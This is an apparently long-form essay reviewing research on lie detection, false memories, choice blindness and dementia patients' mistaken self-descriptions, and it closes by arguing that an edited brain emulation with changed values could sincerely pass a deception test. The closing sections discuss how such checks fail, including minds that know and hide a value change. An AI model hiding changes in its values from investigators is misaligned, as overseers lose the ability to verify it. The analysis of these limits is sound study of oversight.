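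The results of the two experiments may be compatible. Abe and colleagues found a difference in one part of the left prefrontal cortex, and averaging measurements over larger areas might hide it. But an investigator would need to know exactly where to look, and so far there is little evidence for that location.

### Comparing many studies

Few experiments include both lies and false memories, so in *Can fMRI discriminate between deception and false memory?* (2019), Yu, Tao and colleagues compared 49 studies of deception (991 participants) with 28 separate studies of false memory (484 participants). Both activated the left superior frontal gyrus, near the top of the frontal lobe. Deception was associated with more activity than false memory in the right superior frontal gyrus, right insula, right superior temporal gyrus and left inferior parietal lobule. The researchers concluded that this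 provides "some evidence" that fMRI can tell the two apart.

Caution about this view seems right, because some of the differences in brain activity between lies and false memories may reflect the tasks used to study them. Participants in deception studies typically deny holding a playing card or taking an object, while those in false-memory studies mostly try to recognise words and pictures. The left inferior parietal lobule is also a poor marker of deceit, because false memories often activate that region too, as Kurkela and Dennis found.

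### When honest errors leave no significant trace

Some people fake memory loss, for example to get compensation for a head injury, by deliberately failing a memory test. Examiners would like to distinguish these wrong answers from the mistakes of someone who is trying. Lee, Au and colleagues (2009), in *Are errors differentiable from deceptive responses when feigning memory impairment?*, compared the two with a word-list recognition task. Faked answers produced significant activity in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, and in the posterior cingulate and precuneus. Unintentional errors produced no significant activity anywhere. The researchers concluded that faking takes more mental work than making a mistake and uses different processes.

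The result is expected if an honest mistake involves no conflict between belief and answer. But failing to find activity is weak evidence that there was none, particularly for errors.

Researchers can tell participants to fake as many answers as the analysis needs, but they have to wait for real mistakes, which are usually much rarer. Suppose a participant fakes 60 answers and makes 12 real errors, and that both raise activity in some region by the same amount. The average for errors comes from a fifth as many trials, so it is √5, or about 2.2, times as noisy. If the faked answers give a z-score of 4, the errors give only about 1.8, just short of the usual cut-off of 1.96. The researcher would find significant activity for faking but not for errors, although the region responded equally to both. To show that the two differ, the researcher has to test the difference directly.

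Honest errors also have different causes. A participant may have forgotten a word, falsely recognised one, guessed or pressed the wrong key. If these errors involve different patterns of brain activity, averaging them can hide the pattern specific to each.

Toglia and colleagues found more prefrontal activity both when people forgot a studied word and when they wrongly accepted a new one than when they answered correctly. The absence of significant activity in Lee and colleagues' experiment therefore probably does not hold for honest errors in general.

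The activity that accompanied faking isn't specific to lies either. Gonsalves and colleagues found that the precuneus was more active when people imagined objects that they later falsely remembered seeing. An examiner who saw activity there could not conclude that the person was faking.

### Lies about opinions

Most of these experiments concern words or recent events, but in *Neural correlates of deception* (2017), Ofen, Whitfield-Gabrieli and colleagues scanned participants who lied or told the truth about their personal experiences or beliefs. Frontal and parietal regions were more active during both kinds of lie. In the right temporal pole, the precuneus and the right amygdala, activity related to lying depended on whether the lie was about an experience or a belief.

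The shared activity suggests that lying involves some of the same processes whatever the lie is about. A deception test could therefore, in principle, apply to "I support this policy" as well as to "I saw a white van." But the researchers compared lies with truthful answers and did not look for opinions that participants reported sincerely but wrongly, so the results don't show whether people can be mistaken about their own beliefs and values.

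Ofen and colleagues also found that preparing to lie activated frontal and parietal regions distinct from those involved in telling the lie. A test that measures brain activity only during the answer could miss a liar's earlier preparation.

### When a delusion passes the test

Langleben and colleagues apply the same reasoning to delusions, which are false beliefs that neither logic nor evidence can shift. A deluded person who states her delusion says something false, but like someone telling the truth, she believes what she says and does not intend to deceive. They argue that a lie detector should not be able to distinguish her from a truthful person, because it responds only to what is going on inside the speaker.

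Langleben and colleagues begin with the case of a psychiatrist who treated a young woman for almost seven years, until the patient stopped coming. Two years later the patient sued, alleging that the psychiatrist had sexually abused her during treatment, which the psychiatrist denied. Both sides asked for polygraph examinations, and both women passed. The two women settled out of court. Langleben and colleagues think the patient probably had a delusion about the relationship, so each woman was telling the truth as she saw it.

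The case illustrates the argument but does little to support it. Langleben and colleagues infer the delusion from the patient's psychology and from how likely they think such abuse was. They offer no independent evidence of what happened, so one of the women may have lied and passed the test.

Polygraph results show how easily this could happen. *Using Brain Imaging for Lie Detection* (Langleben and Moriarty, 2012) cites a meta-analysis for the US Department of Defense in which the polygraph caught 59% of liars and cleared 92% of honest people. If the two women's results are independent, both will pass about 85% of the time when both are sincere, and about 38% of the time when one is lying. Two passes are therefore only about 2.2 times as likely if both women are sincere as if one is lying.

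The argument doesn't depend on the case, because its only premises are that lie detectors respond to signs of intended deception and that a sincerely mistaken person has no such intention. It therefore also applies to the second witness, who isn't deluded and might change her mind if the police showed her a photograph.

In practice, the second premise is safer than the first. Sincere people may still produce activity that resembles the signs of deception, as the fNIRS results suggest, and a deluded person may not be fully certain of the delusion. Langleben and colleagues expect brain activity in deluded patients to range from patterns typical of truth to those typical of deception. They also predict that as treatment works and a patient begins to doubt the delusion, the activity that accompanies stating it should shift from the pattern for truth towards the pattern for lies. They offer this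 as a hypothesis and call for controlled experiments with delusional patients to test it.

Their two-stage account also allows for another kind of test. They cite the early evidence for sensory reactivation as a reason to think that a delusion or false memory might still differ from a true memory in the first stage, when the person retrieves it. But a test for that difference would test memory rather than deception, and it would be limited by the poor single-case accuracy of the decoders for history.

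### How well fMRI detects lies

Under laboratory conditions, a brain scanner can often detect lies. Langleben and Moriarty report that by 2005 researchers could distinguish lies from truth in healthy people with more than 75% accuracy. Wagner and colleagues describe three staged thefts in which participants took one of two objects, hid it and then denied having taken either. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 90%.

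These experiments may not have measured lying. Participants usually give false answers because the researchers told them to, and the researchers know which answers are false. On the traditional definition, a liar must intend to make someone believe the lie, and a participant who is following instructions may not. The brain activity could instead come from following an awkward rule.

Brain activity that appears to show lying may also reflect memory and attention. A participant who has chosen an object, handled it and hidden it will remember it better than the object left behind, and will notice it more when it appears on the screen. Wagner and colleagues describe an experiment by Hakun and others in which participants were supposed to lie about one item. That item raised brain activity whether or not they were lying about it at the time. A test that detects responses to meaningful items could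 incriminate an innocent person who had good reason to remember the object.

A few experiments let participants decide for themselves whether to lie. In 2009 Greene and Paxton asked people to predict coin flips, supposedly to study psychic ability. On some trials participants predicted privately and reported afterwards whether they had been right, so they could cheat for money. The researchers identified the cheats by their improbably high success rates. In this group, prefrontal activity rose when participants took a chance to cheat, and rose even more when they passed one up and reported a loss. Among honest participants, reporting a loss when they could have cheated had no significant effect on prefrontal activity.

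The extra activity in the cheats may have come from considering a lie or resisting the temptation. Either way, an examiner who relied on prefrontal activity would have suspected them more when they were telling the truth.

Brain activity during a lie may also depend on what the liar risks. *Reputation risk during dishonest social decision-making modulates anterior insular and cingulate cortex* (2023) reports an experiment in which participants lied spontaneously. Lying activated the anterior cingulate, the anterior insula on both sides, part of the left prefrontal cortex and two other regions. In most of these regions, activity seemed to rise mainly when lying put the participant's reputation at risk, although this pattern was statistically reliable in only one part of the left insula. If the pattern holds more widely, a test based on these regions could miss a liar who sees little risk to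 his reputation.

Liars can also interfere with the test. Wagner and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment by Ganis and others that detected deception with 100% accuracy until participants learned to make imperceptible movements of a finger or toe when irrelevant items appeared. Accuracy then fell to 33%.

For a mistaken witness, it matters more that the test rarely accuses honest people. Kozel and colleagues tested participants about a staged crime, using only people whose lies about another staged crime their method had already detected. The method flagged everyone who had committed the second crime, but also 67% of those who had not. At that error rate, the mistaken witness would probably fail even if her brain activity were exactly like an accurate witness's.

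Langleben and Moriarty argue that these error rates are the main gap in the evidence, and that only large clinical trials can fill it. Langleben makes this criticism despite having helped to develop a method that a company called No Lie MRI went on to sell. Opancina and colleagues favour using fMRI in serious security cases, but they write in their 2024 review that no method of detecting concealed information has proved reliable. They cite a trial in which examiners using fMRI were 24% more likely to detect concealed information than examiners using a polygraph. But the trial used a concealed information test, which does not measure deception.

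### United States v. Semrau

American courts have so far kept out this evidence from brain scans. In *United States v. Semrau*, a defendant accused of defrauding Medicare, the public health insurance programme, wanted to show that he was honest when he denied intending to break the law. Steven Laken, the head of the company Cephos, scanned his brain in three sessions and was prepared to testify that he was telling the truth. One session had indicated deception, but Laken discounted it, saying Semrau had been tired.

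A federal court in Tennessee excluded the evidence in 2010, and an appeals court agreed in 2012. The trial court's reasons included that scientists did not generally accept the method, that its error rates outside the laboratory were unknown, and that the laboratory experiments differed from Semrau's situation. Laken also acknowledged that the scans did not show whether Semrau had answered any particular question truthfully. He said it was "certainly possible" that Semrau had lied on some of the most significant ones.

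Better technology might answer these objections, and the trial court left open the possibility of admitting such evidence in future. But Laken scanned Semrau long after the events, so even a perfect deception test could have shown only what Semrau believed at the time of the scan about his past intentions.

### What a pass is worth

A deception test could be most useful to a mistaken witness when the police already know that her statement is false. Suppose traffic camera footage shows a grey van, and a detective thinks it equally likely that the second witness is lying or mistaken. She passes a test with the polygraph's estimated error rates, which an honest person passes 92% of the time and a liar 41%. The chance that she is honest rises from 50% to about 69%. This is far from proof, but it gives the detective some reason to ask what she heard at the scene before accusing her of protecting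 somebody.

Without the footage, the detective also has to consider that the witness may be right. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that, before the test, she is equally likely to be accurate, mistaken or lying, and that accurate and mistaken witnesses pass equally often.

| | Before the test | After passing a perfect deception test | After passing with the polygraph's error rates |
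|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 33% | 50% | 41% |
| Sincerely mistaken | 33% | 50% | 41% |
| Lying | 33% | 0% | 18% |

Passing makes it more likely that the van was white, but only because it makes lying less likely. It makes a sincere error more likely by exactly the same amount. In general,

P(accurate | pass) / P(mistaken | pass) = P(accurate) / P(mistaken),

so a more accurate deception test would not help the detective to choose between the two.

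Mistaken witnesses could pass a brain-based lie test less often than accurate ones if false memories raise prefrontal activity as much as lies do. Passing would then be slight evidence that a witness's memory is accurate. But the test would provide this evidence only by failing more of the honestly mistaken witnesses it was supposed to clear.

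## Whether people can be sincerely wrong about their own values

Suppose the detective asks the first witness, who lied about the van to protect his brother, whether honesty matters to him, and he says it does. That could be another lie. It could also be true, if he cares about honesty but cares about his brother more. Or he could believe it and be wrong, because he lies whenever it suits him and has never noticed.

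The evidence on sincere error so far concerns events, such as whether a word appeared on a list. An experimenter can check a claim about an event against a record, but there is no similar record of what a person values. Someone who says "I have always opposed the death penalty" may be wrong about the past even if she opposes it now. It is harder to show that a person is wrong about her present values, for example when she says "other people's feelings matter to me".

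### Earlier attitudes remembered as the present ones

In 1973 Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on several social issues, including whether bussing children to school would help racial integration. A couple of weeks later the researchers changed the students' views on bussing and asked them to recall their original answers. The students misremembered their new opinions as their original ones. PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, which describes the experiment, concludes that people can become convinced they have always held a new attitude.

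Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, cites a 1970 study that found the same tendency. People recalled their earlier attitudes as similar to their current ones, even when they had only just changed their minds. She connects this with self-perception theory, which holds that people who lack clear inner evidence of their attitudes infer them from outside cues such as their own behaviour. A student asked for her old opinion may therefore have no stored answer, and instead assume that she thought the same two weeks ago as she does now, which is usually a safe assumption.

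Relying on people's accounts of their own values is less safe over longer periods. Markus (1986), in *Stability and change in political attitudes*, compared the political attitudes people had expressed over the years with how they later recalled and explained them. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) cite his study among several showing that political positions are not stable over time, so there are many changes people could forget.

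None of this shows that people are wrong about their present attitudes. A student who now supports bussing and says so is telling the truth, and only her claim that she always supported it is false. But that error would stop her from noticing that her view had changed, so if asked, she would sincerely say it hadn't.

### Moral answers that people had not given

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a conjuring trick to look for errors people make about their present attitudes. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news.

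The statements on the first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a second set of statements, some of which meant the opposite of the originals. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had given a 9 to "large scale governmental surveillance of e-mail and Internet traffic ought to be forbidden" now saw that 9 beside a statement that it ought to be permitted. The experimenter asked each participant to read three answers aloud and explain them, and two of the three were for reversed statements.

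Participants noticed 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, even counting those who said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Overall, 69% accepted at least one reversal. People who described their moral convictions as strong were no more likely to notice a reversal. Those who had given more extreme ratings noticed more often, but they still missed 31% of the reversals when their original rating was at either end of the scale.

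Many participants then argued for the position they had rejected minutes earlier. Three raters, who did not know the original answers, judged transcripts of the explanations. For 53% of participants, all three agreed that at least one explanation supported the opposite of the original view. People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that they have received something other than what they chose.

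Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, repeated the trick during a Swedish general election. They altered people's answers on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, so that the answers placed each person in the opposite camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers.

Participants may have noticed the reversals and played along to avoid embarrassment, since they were talking to a stranger who had just summed up the altered answer with a question such as "so you do agree that…?" In the park experiment, the researchers tried to make correction easy by telling participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. Anyone who noticed a mismatch could also blame a misreading or a slip of the pen, as people who did notice usually did. At the end, the researchers explained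 the trick and asked whether participants had suspected anything. This gave anyone who had knowingly defended the wrong answer a reason to say so, but most participants seemed surprised.

This is a fairly good case for sincerity, but *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) reports that participants in a version run in Argentina were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they did not detect the change. They may therefore have believed what they were saying, but less firmly than they believed their own answers.

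Even if participants were completely sincere, it would be unclear what they were wrong about. A man who first said that surveillance should be forbidden, and then defended permitting it, was certainly wrong about his earlier answer. If he still opposed surveillance as he spoke, he was also misdescribing a present value. But if arguing for surveillance had persuaded him, he was describing his new attitude correctly, and if he had never had a settled view, he had none to misdescribe.

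Some evidence suggests that attitudes do change. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that within seconds of choosing, people in choice blindness experiments have shown a stronger preference for the option they were wrongly given. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reports that false feedback about their survey answers made American voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily". The researchers think participants interpreted their supposed answers and inferred the reasons behind them.

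Researchers reported a shift in voting intentions in the Swedish election experiment but found none in the Argentine one. Asking participants again later would help show whether their attitudes had changed. If the man still supported surveillance, his attitude had changed, but if he went back to opposing it, he had probably misdescribed a lasting attitude. In the park experiment, the researchers revealed the trick at the end of the session, so they could not see whether the reversed opinions would have lasted.

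### Selfish choices remembered as fairer

People also judge their values by what they remember doing, and those memories can be wrong. Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, ran five experiments with 3,190 people. Each participant decided five times how to divide money with an anonymous partner. After a short arithmetic test, participants had to recall the average percentage they had given away, with a bonus for accuracy.

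In the second experiment, participants also stated the largest share that the person dividing the money could acceptably keep. Of 234 people, 69 gave less than their own standard required, and on average these people recalled giving more than they had. The other 165 showed no such bias. A third experiment, in which each percentage point of error reduced the bonus, found the same pattern.

Carlson and colleagues favour a motivated explanation, in which people misremember their choices to protect their view of themselves as moral. Participants who remembered poorly might instead have guessed that they had done what they usually think is right. If so, people who had given more than their standard required should have recalled giving less than they did, but on average they recalled their choices without bias.

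To test this, the researchers forced a further group to make the same choices as earlier participants and told them they bore no responsibility. Among those whose forced choices broke their own standard, the 138 who felt no responsibility showed no bias in recall, while the 79 who felt responsible anyway recalled being more generous than they had been. This fits the motivated explanation, but the researchers could not assign feelings of responsibility at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

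Carlson and colleagues considered whether participants knew the true figure and gave up some of the bonus to look better. They think this less likely, because the choices were anonymous and participants' general wish to appear good had little or no relation to their answers. But the bias was smaller in the third experiment, where exaggeration cost more. The average error was 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 in the second experiment. This could mean some people had exaggerated knowingly. It could also reflect other differences, since the second experiment took place in a laboratory and the third online.

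The bias is weak evidence about any one person. In the third experiment, 143 people fell short of their own standard, but only 64 of them misremembered their average at all, and roughly two thirds of those erred in the flattering direction. The finding also concerns conduct rather than values. Participants who erred were wrong about whether they had lived up to their stated standard of fairness, but nothing suggests that they were wrong about the standard itself. A person who makes this error repeatedly could come to describe herself as fairer than her choices show.

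### When disease changes a person's character

The closest human case to an edited brain emulation is a brain disease that changes a person's character but leaves them able to describe themselves. One such disease is frontotemporal dementia, which destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. People with its behavioural variant may become cold, withdrawn or impulsive before they have any obvious trouble with memory.

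Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues (2005), in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia*, studied twelve patients with this variant, ten with early Alzheimer's disease and eleven healthy older adults. Each participant described their current personality on a questionnaire covering eight traits. A close relative, usually the spouse, filled in the same questionnaire twice, once describing the person now and once describing them before the illness.

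The table shows the six traits on which the frontotemporal patients' self-ratings were closer to the relatives' account of the past. Ten points on the scale equal one standard deviation in the general population.

| Trait | Change since before the illness, according to relatives | Self-rating minus relatives' rating of the patient now | Self-rating minus relatives' rating of the patient before |
|---|---|---|---|
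| Aloof, introverted | +21.9 | −20.7 | +1.3 |
| Unassured, submissive | +16.6 | −15.4 | +1.2 |
| Gregarious, extraverted | −21.4 | +18.8 | −2.6 |
| Assured, dominant | −16.0 | +8.9 | −7.1 |
| Cold-hearted | +10.8 | −15.5 | −4.8 |
| Warm, agreeable | −7.4 | +12.3 | +4.9 |

According to their relatives, the patients had become about two standard deviations more aloof. The patients' own ratings reflected almost none of that change and were within 1.3 points of their relatives' ratings of how they used to be. On the other two traits, which had hardly changed, the patients' self-ratings were about equally far from their relatives' ratings of how they used to be and how they were now.

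Rankin and colleagues suggest that the patients had an outdated self-image. On this hypothesis, a person forms a picture of their own character while the brain systems for self-knowledge still work. The disease then changes their character and damages the systems that would update the picture. When the patient answers a questionnaire, they sincerely describe their old character. The hypothesis also explains why the answers did not look random, as they might have if the patients had been too impaired to use the questionnaire.

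The students in Goethals and Reckman's experiment made the opposite error. They knew their present attitude but wrongly projected it into the past, whereas these patients mistook their past character for their present one. People in either group might say they hadn't changed.

Concern for other people is closer to a value than traits such as aloofness are. *Neural substrates of socioemotional self-awareness in neurodegenerative disease* (Sollberger, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) measured this concern in 83 patients and 19 healthy older adults. Relatives gave the 28 patients with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia an average score of 21.0 for empathic concern, against 28.8 for the healthy group. The patients rated themselves 5.8 points higher than their relatives did, which puts their average self-rating at 26.8. They therefore described themselves as nearly as concerned for others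 as the healthy participants did, whose average self-rating was 28.0.

Patients also report little change when researchers ask about it directly. In *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2020), fifteen patients with the behavioural variant and people who knew them well rated how far the patients' behaviour had changed. For apathy, the median change was 1 point according to the patients and 38 according to the informants. For disinhibition, the medians were 0 and 19. The patients' answers ranged widely, however, so some did notice a change.

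### An outdated self-image or a flattering one

Frontotemporal dementia mostly changes people for the worse, so a patient who describes his former self also describes a more likeable person. An outdated self-image, wishful thinking, and a deliberate attempt to save face could therefore all produce much the same answers.

The table contains some evidence that the patients flattered themselves. If they had only failed to update their self-image, their self-ratings should match their relatives' ratings of how they used to be. But they rated themselves about five points less cold-hearted and five points warmer than their relatives said they had ever been. They also seem to have noticed a little under half of their decline in dominance. An outdated self-image fits the ratings very well on three of the six traits and only roughly on the other three.

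The twelve patients may also have described what most people are like, rather than what they themselves had been like. If their former personalities were about average, the two descriptions would have similar group averages. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether a patient who used to be unusually shy still describes himself that way.

Patient R comes close to providing this check. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* describes him as profoundly amnesic. According to his family, R was introverted and reserved before his brain damage and has since become outgoing, but he sees himself as closer to the reserved man they used to know. He is probably not flattering himself, because sociability is usually considered attractive and he describes himself as less sociable than his family does. But R is only one case, and his brain damage was not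 caused by dementia.

Amnesia offers a simple explanation for R's error, because he can't remember the times he was outgoing. Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, give a similar account of Alzheimer's disease. They cite an experiment in which patients judged their own memory more accurately just after taking a test, but went back to their old estimate within an hour. The patients could tell how they were doing, but this did not update their long-term view of themselves.

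Forgetting is a weaker explanation for the lack of insight in frontotemporal dementia. *Mistakes, Too Few to Mention?* notes that patients with the behavioural variant usually remember events relatively well but still lack insight. Rankin and colleagues propose that these patients still take in information about themselves, but that damage to frontal and nearby regions prevents them from judging its importance and correcting their errors. They call this explanation speculative.

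Sollberger and colleagues looked for the brain damage that goes with this lack of insight. The more people overrated their own empathic concern, the less tissue they tended to have towards the front and underside of the temporal lobe, mainly on the right. Earlier research had linked these areas to self-knowledge and to understanding other people's feelings. People who underrated themselves showed no such pattern, which suggests that the two errors have different causes. The finding links a sincere error about character to a measurable feature of the brain, but only as a trend across a group. It could not show whether a particular self-description was wrong, and a healthy person could be just as mistaken without any tissue loss.

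### Whether relatives are a sound standard

All these studies of dementia treat relatives' ratings as the best available account of the patient. But a husband who has spent three years caring for his wife may be exhausted and resentful, and may describe her as colder than she is. His description of her before the illness also relies on memory, which can be wrong.

That memory could be wrong in either direction. He might idealise the years before the illness, which would exaggerate how much his wife has changed. Or, like the students, he might let his present view of her influence how he remembers her, which would make the change look smaller. If relatives made the second mistake, the patients had changed even more than Rankin and colleagues found.

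People often disagree about each other's personalities anyway. In *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status*, Tolea and Galvin (2020) compared the ratings of 79 patients and their caregivers. Agreement on openness, agreeableness and extraversion was about 0.4 to 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement. They also note that relatives asked about lifelong traits often describe the person as they were before the disease.

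Still, relatives' ratings seem to work reasonably well for healthy people. In Rankin and colleagues' healthy group, average self-ratings were within five points of relatives' ratings on all eight traits. *Behavioural changes in frontotemporal dementia and their cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates* (2025) reports that self-ratings and caregivers' ratings of apathy correlated at 0.50 to 0.71 among healthy people, but at only 0.17 to 0.25 among patients with the behavioural variant. None of the patients' correlations was statistically significant.

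Disease therefore seems to disrupt a match that normally exists. The correlations alone can't show whether the patient or the caregiver is wrong, since caring for someone with dementia might also distort a relative's judgement. *Functional Impairment in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* (2025) acknowledges that the relationship can influence relatives' ratings, but says they are widely regarded as the most valid approach. The gap is also large enough that relatives' misjudgement is unlikely to explain all of it. Still, directly observing how patients treat other people would provide better evidence than asking a spouse.

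### What makes a self-report of values false

A self-report can be false only if there is a fact it gets wrong. For a trait like aloofness, that fact is mostly how the person behaves around others. It is less obvious what the fact would be for a value, or whether there is one.

Survey researchers have argued about a version of this question for decades. When they ask people the same political question several times, the answers often change. As Lowenthal and Loewenstein recount, Converse found in 1964 that some answers varied almost at random, and he called these "non-attitudes". Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe the opposing view, that people have stable "true attitudes" and the variation comes from measurement error. A third possibility is that people hold partly conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind.

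A sincere answer can be false if people have true attitudes that the answer fails to match. But if people assemble their answers on the spot, there may be no single attitude to match. A person who supports surveillance on Monday and opposes it on Tuesday might then be reporting honestly both times, and would be mistaken only if she claimed her view was settled.

Hall and colleagues considered counting an attitude as real only if the person notices when their answer is reversed. They were reluctant to accept this test because it would mean that about half of Swedes had no attitudes on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They could instead have blamed the rating scale for missing people's true attitudes, but participants often argued very convincingly for the reversed answers. The experiment is weak evidence that people can be wrong about a settled value, because it doesn't establish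 which of the participants' values were settled.

Some philosophers question whether a sincere statement of one's values can be false in the ordinary way. When someone asks the first witness whether he values honesty, he usually considers whether honesty is worth caring about and makes up his mind, rather than searching his mind for the value as he might search his memory for the colour of a van. On this view, "I value honesty" is partly a commitment, and making it helps to give him the value. That would also explain why his word has a special authority about his values that it lacks about the colour of a van.

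Choice blindness experiments offer some support for this view, since people who defend an attitude may come to hold it. They also suggest that acquiring values this way is less dignified than the philosophers' account implies, because participants argued themselves into positions that experimenters had given them by altering their survey answers with a strip of glue.

The usual reply is that a commitment has to make some difference to what a person does. If the witness says he values honesty but lies whenever it is convenient, feels no discomfort and makes no attempt to change, his statement has not given him the value. He may sincerely approve of honesty and still give it no weight in his own choices.

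But one lie doesn't settle the matter, because people fail to live up to values they really hold. How they react to the failure is often more informative. In Carlson and colleagues' experiments, people who fell short of their own standard of fairness misremembered their choices if they felt responsible for them. They would have had little reason to misremember if they had not cared about being fair. Their bias suggests that they did value fairness, at least partly, even though they were wrong to believe they had acted fairly.

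Illness can also make a person's conduct misleading to an observer. A patient with apathy may still care about his daughter but be unable to start the phone call that would show it. His wife sees only that he never rings, so his own account could be more accurate than hers. Lenzoni and colleagues add that patients may adjust their behaviour and feelings to a change they do not explicitly know about, so what a patient says about himself can be more out of date than his conduct.

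It therefore helps to separate three claims that a patient might make:

- "People ought to be kind" expresses an ideal. He may sincerely hold it throughout the illness, and nothing in these studies shows that he is wrong about holding it.
- "I am kind to people" describes his conduct, and other people can check it.
- "Other people's feelings matter to me" is about what moves him. It is false if their distress no longer affects his feelings or his choices, including when he is able to act and helping would cost him something.

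The dementia studies provide good evidence of sincere error about the second claim and reasonable evidence about the third. They show less about the first, which the philosophers' view protects best. There is also a dispute about which values belong to a patient whose character has changed. *Authenticity and brain health* (2023) raises the possibility that people with Alzheimer's disease might be authentic only to their past selves. If a patient's real values are the ones he held before the illness, his self-description might be correct even though his behaviour fails to express those values.

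That may be the right way to think about what his family owes him, but it doesn't help predict what he will do. If his daughter wants to know whether he will comfort her child, she needs to know what motivates him now, because he can sincerely answer "of course I will" and be wrong.

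## Whether a mind with changed values would pass a deception test

Suppose that engineers make a brain emulation of the second witness, the woman who misremembers the van. They later edit its software to make her work faster, and accidentally weaken the effect that other people's distress has on her. An investigator then asks whether other people's feelings matter to her. She still remembers sitting up with sick friends and crying over the injured cyclist, because the edit didn't change those memories, so she says yes and believes it, though it is no longer true.

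The argument that a deception test would miss the change has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A deception test responds to signs that a speaker does not believe what she is saying.
2. An edit can change a mind's values without changing its beliefs about its values.
3. When someone asks such a mind about its values, it says what it believes.
4. Therefore the test finds no sign of deception, and the mind passes although its answer is false.

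The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

### How well the evidence supports the premises

The premise about deception tests is nearly true by definition. Langleben and colleagues rely on it in their argument about delusions, and suggest redefining a delusion as a false belief "that has a brain signature of truth".

Honest people sometimes fail real tests, and some tests respond to more than disbelief. *The roles of deception, intention to deceive, and motivation to avoid detection* reports an experiment in which participants answered "yes", answered "no" or stayed silent while researchers measured their skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. A deceptive "no" to the relevant question produced a larger response. But the researchers could pick out the relevant item better than chance even when participants told the truth or said nothing, so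 the response must partly reflect how much a question matters to the person. If the edited woman cares less about other people, a question about their feelings may produce a weaker response in her, so a test based on arousal could be easier for her to pass than before the edit.

The premise about editing is the hypothetical one, because nobody has emulated a person, let alone edited an emulation. The nearest human evidence comes from patients with frontotemporal dementia, who described their former personalities as their current ones, and to a lesser extent from choice blindness.

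Work on emulation suggests that an edit could have this effect by accident. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue that making an emulation would take a database of the brain's small parts and the rules by which they change, but little understanding of the whole. They think it entirely possible to know every component without understanding how they produce intelligence. Engineers in that position could also alter a mind without knowing which parts hold its values and which hold its beliefs about those values.

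In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects developers to experiment with changes to emulations that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or different genes. Most would leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. He warns that competition could force developers to adopt productive edits that risk causing insanity or changed values. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) suggests that the earliest useful emulations might loosely resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom developers have gradually altered to perform better. If so, the comparison with brain disease may be closer than it looks, since amnesia probably explains patient R's outdated picture of himself.

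But neither of Shulman's papers claims that a mind with changed values would fail to notice the change. Whether it noticed might depend on how it answers questions about itself. If the woman answered from memory, she would say what she has always said. If she instead imagined a friend in tears and paid attention to her feelings, she would feel less than she did before the edit and might well give a different answer.

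The analogy with dementia has a weakness, because the disease may also have damaged the patients' ability to correct their picture of themselves. An edit that changed a value but left that ability intact could be much easier to notice.

People learn about their values partly by watching what they do over time, and a newly edited mind has not done anything yet. After a month of ignoring crying colleagues, the woman might realize that something was wrong. She would not have that month under one of Shulman's proposals, in which emulations could agree to be deleted after a short period of work so that experience has no chance to change their values. Fresh copies of the same saved state would then replace them. If that saved state already had a changed value, each copy would start with the same outdated self-image and be deleted before it had much chance to correct it.

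The premise that the mind says what it believes needs the least defence. An edited mind can hide a change in its values only if it knows about the change, though it could lie about its values for many reasons, such as to keep its job.

But if stating a value partly means committing to it, the woman's "I value kindness" may be true simply because she sincerely endorses kindness. The argument therefore works best for claims about what motivates a person, which are also the claims an employer or government would most want to check.

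### A hundred edited minds

Some invented numbers show how much a deception test would miss. Suppose engineers edit 100 minds and the edit changes the values of 20. Five of these know that their values have changed and hide it, while the other 15 do not know. An investigator asks all 100 whether they still have the values they had before, and all of them say yes. (A mind that knew and admitted it would need no test.)

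A perfect deception test catches the five that are lying. The other 95 pass, including 15 with changed values. The table compares these results with those of a test that has the polygraph's estimated error rates, at which 92% of honest people and 41% of liars pass.

| Group | Minds | Pass a perfect test | Pass at the polygraph's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values unchanged | 80 | 80 | 73.6 |
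| Values changed, mind does not know | 15 | 15 | 13.8 |
| Values changed, mind knows and hides it | 5 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Total | 100 | 95 | 89.5 |
| Changed minds as a share of the total | 20% | 15.8% | 17.7% |

Before any test, the chance that a given mind has changed values is 20%. Passing the polygraph-like test lowers it to about 18%. Passing a perfect test lowers it to about 16%, so improving on the polygraph could lower it by at most about two more percentage points.

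In general, if a fraction *c* of the minds have changed values, and a fraction *k* of those know and hide it, then

P(changed | pass a perfect test) = *c*(1 − *k*) / (1 − *ck*).

The result depends heavily on *k*. If nine in ten of the changed minds knew, passing would lower the risk from 20% to about 2%. If none of them knew, the investigator would learn nothing from a pass. A deception test could therefore fail badly, but we can't say how often it would, because there is no way to estimate *k* for emulations today.

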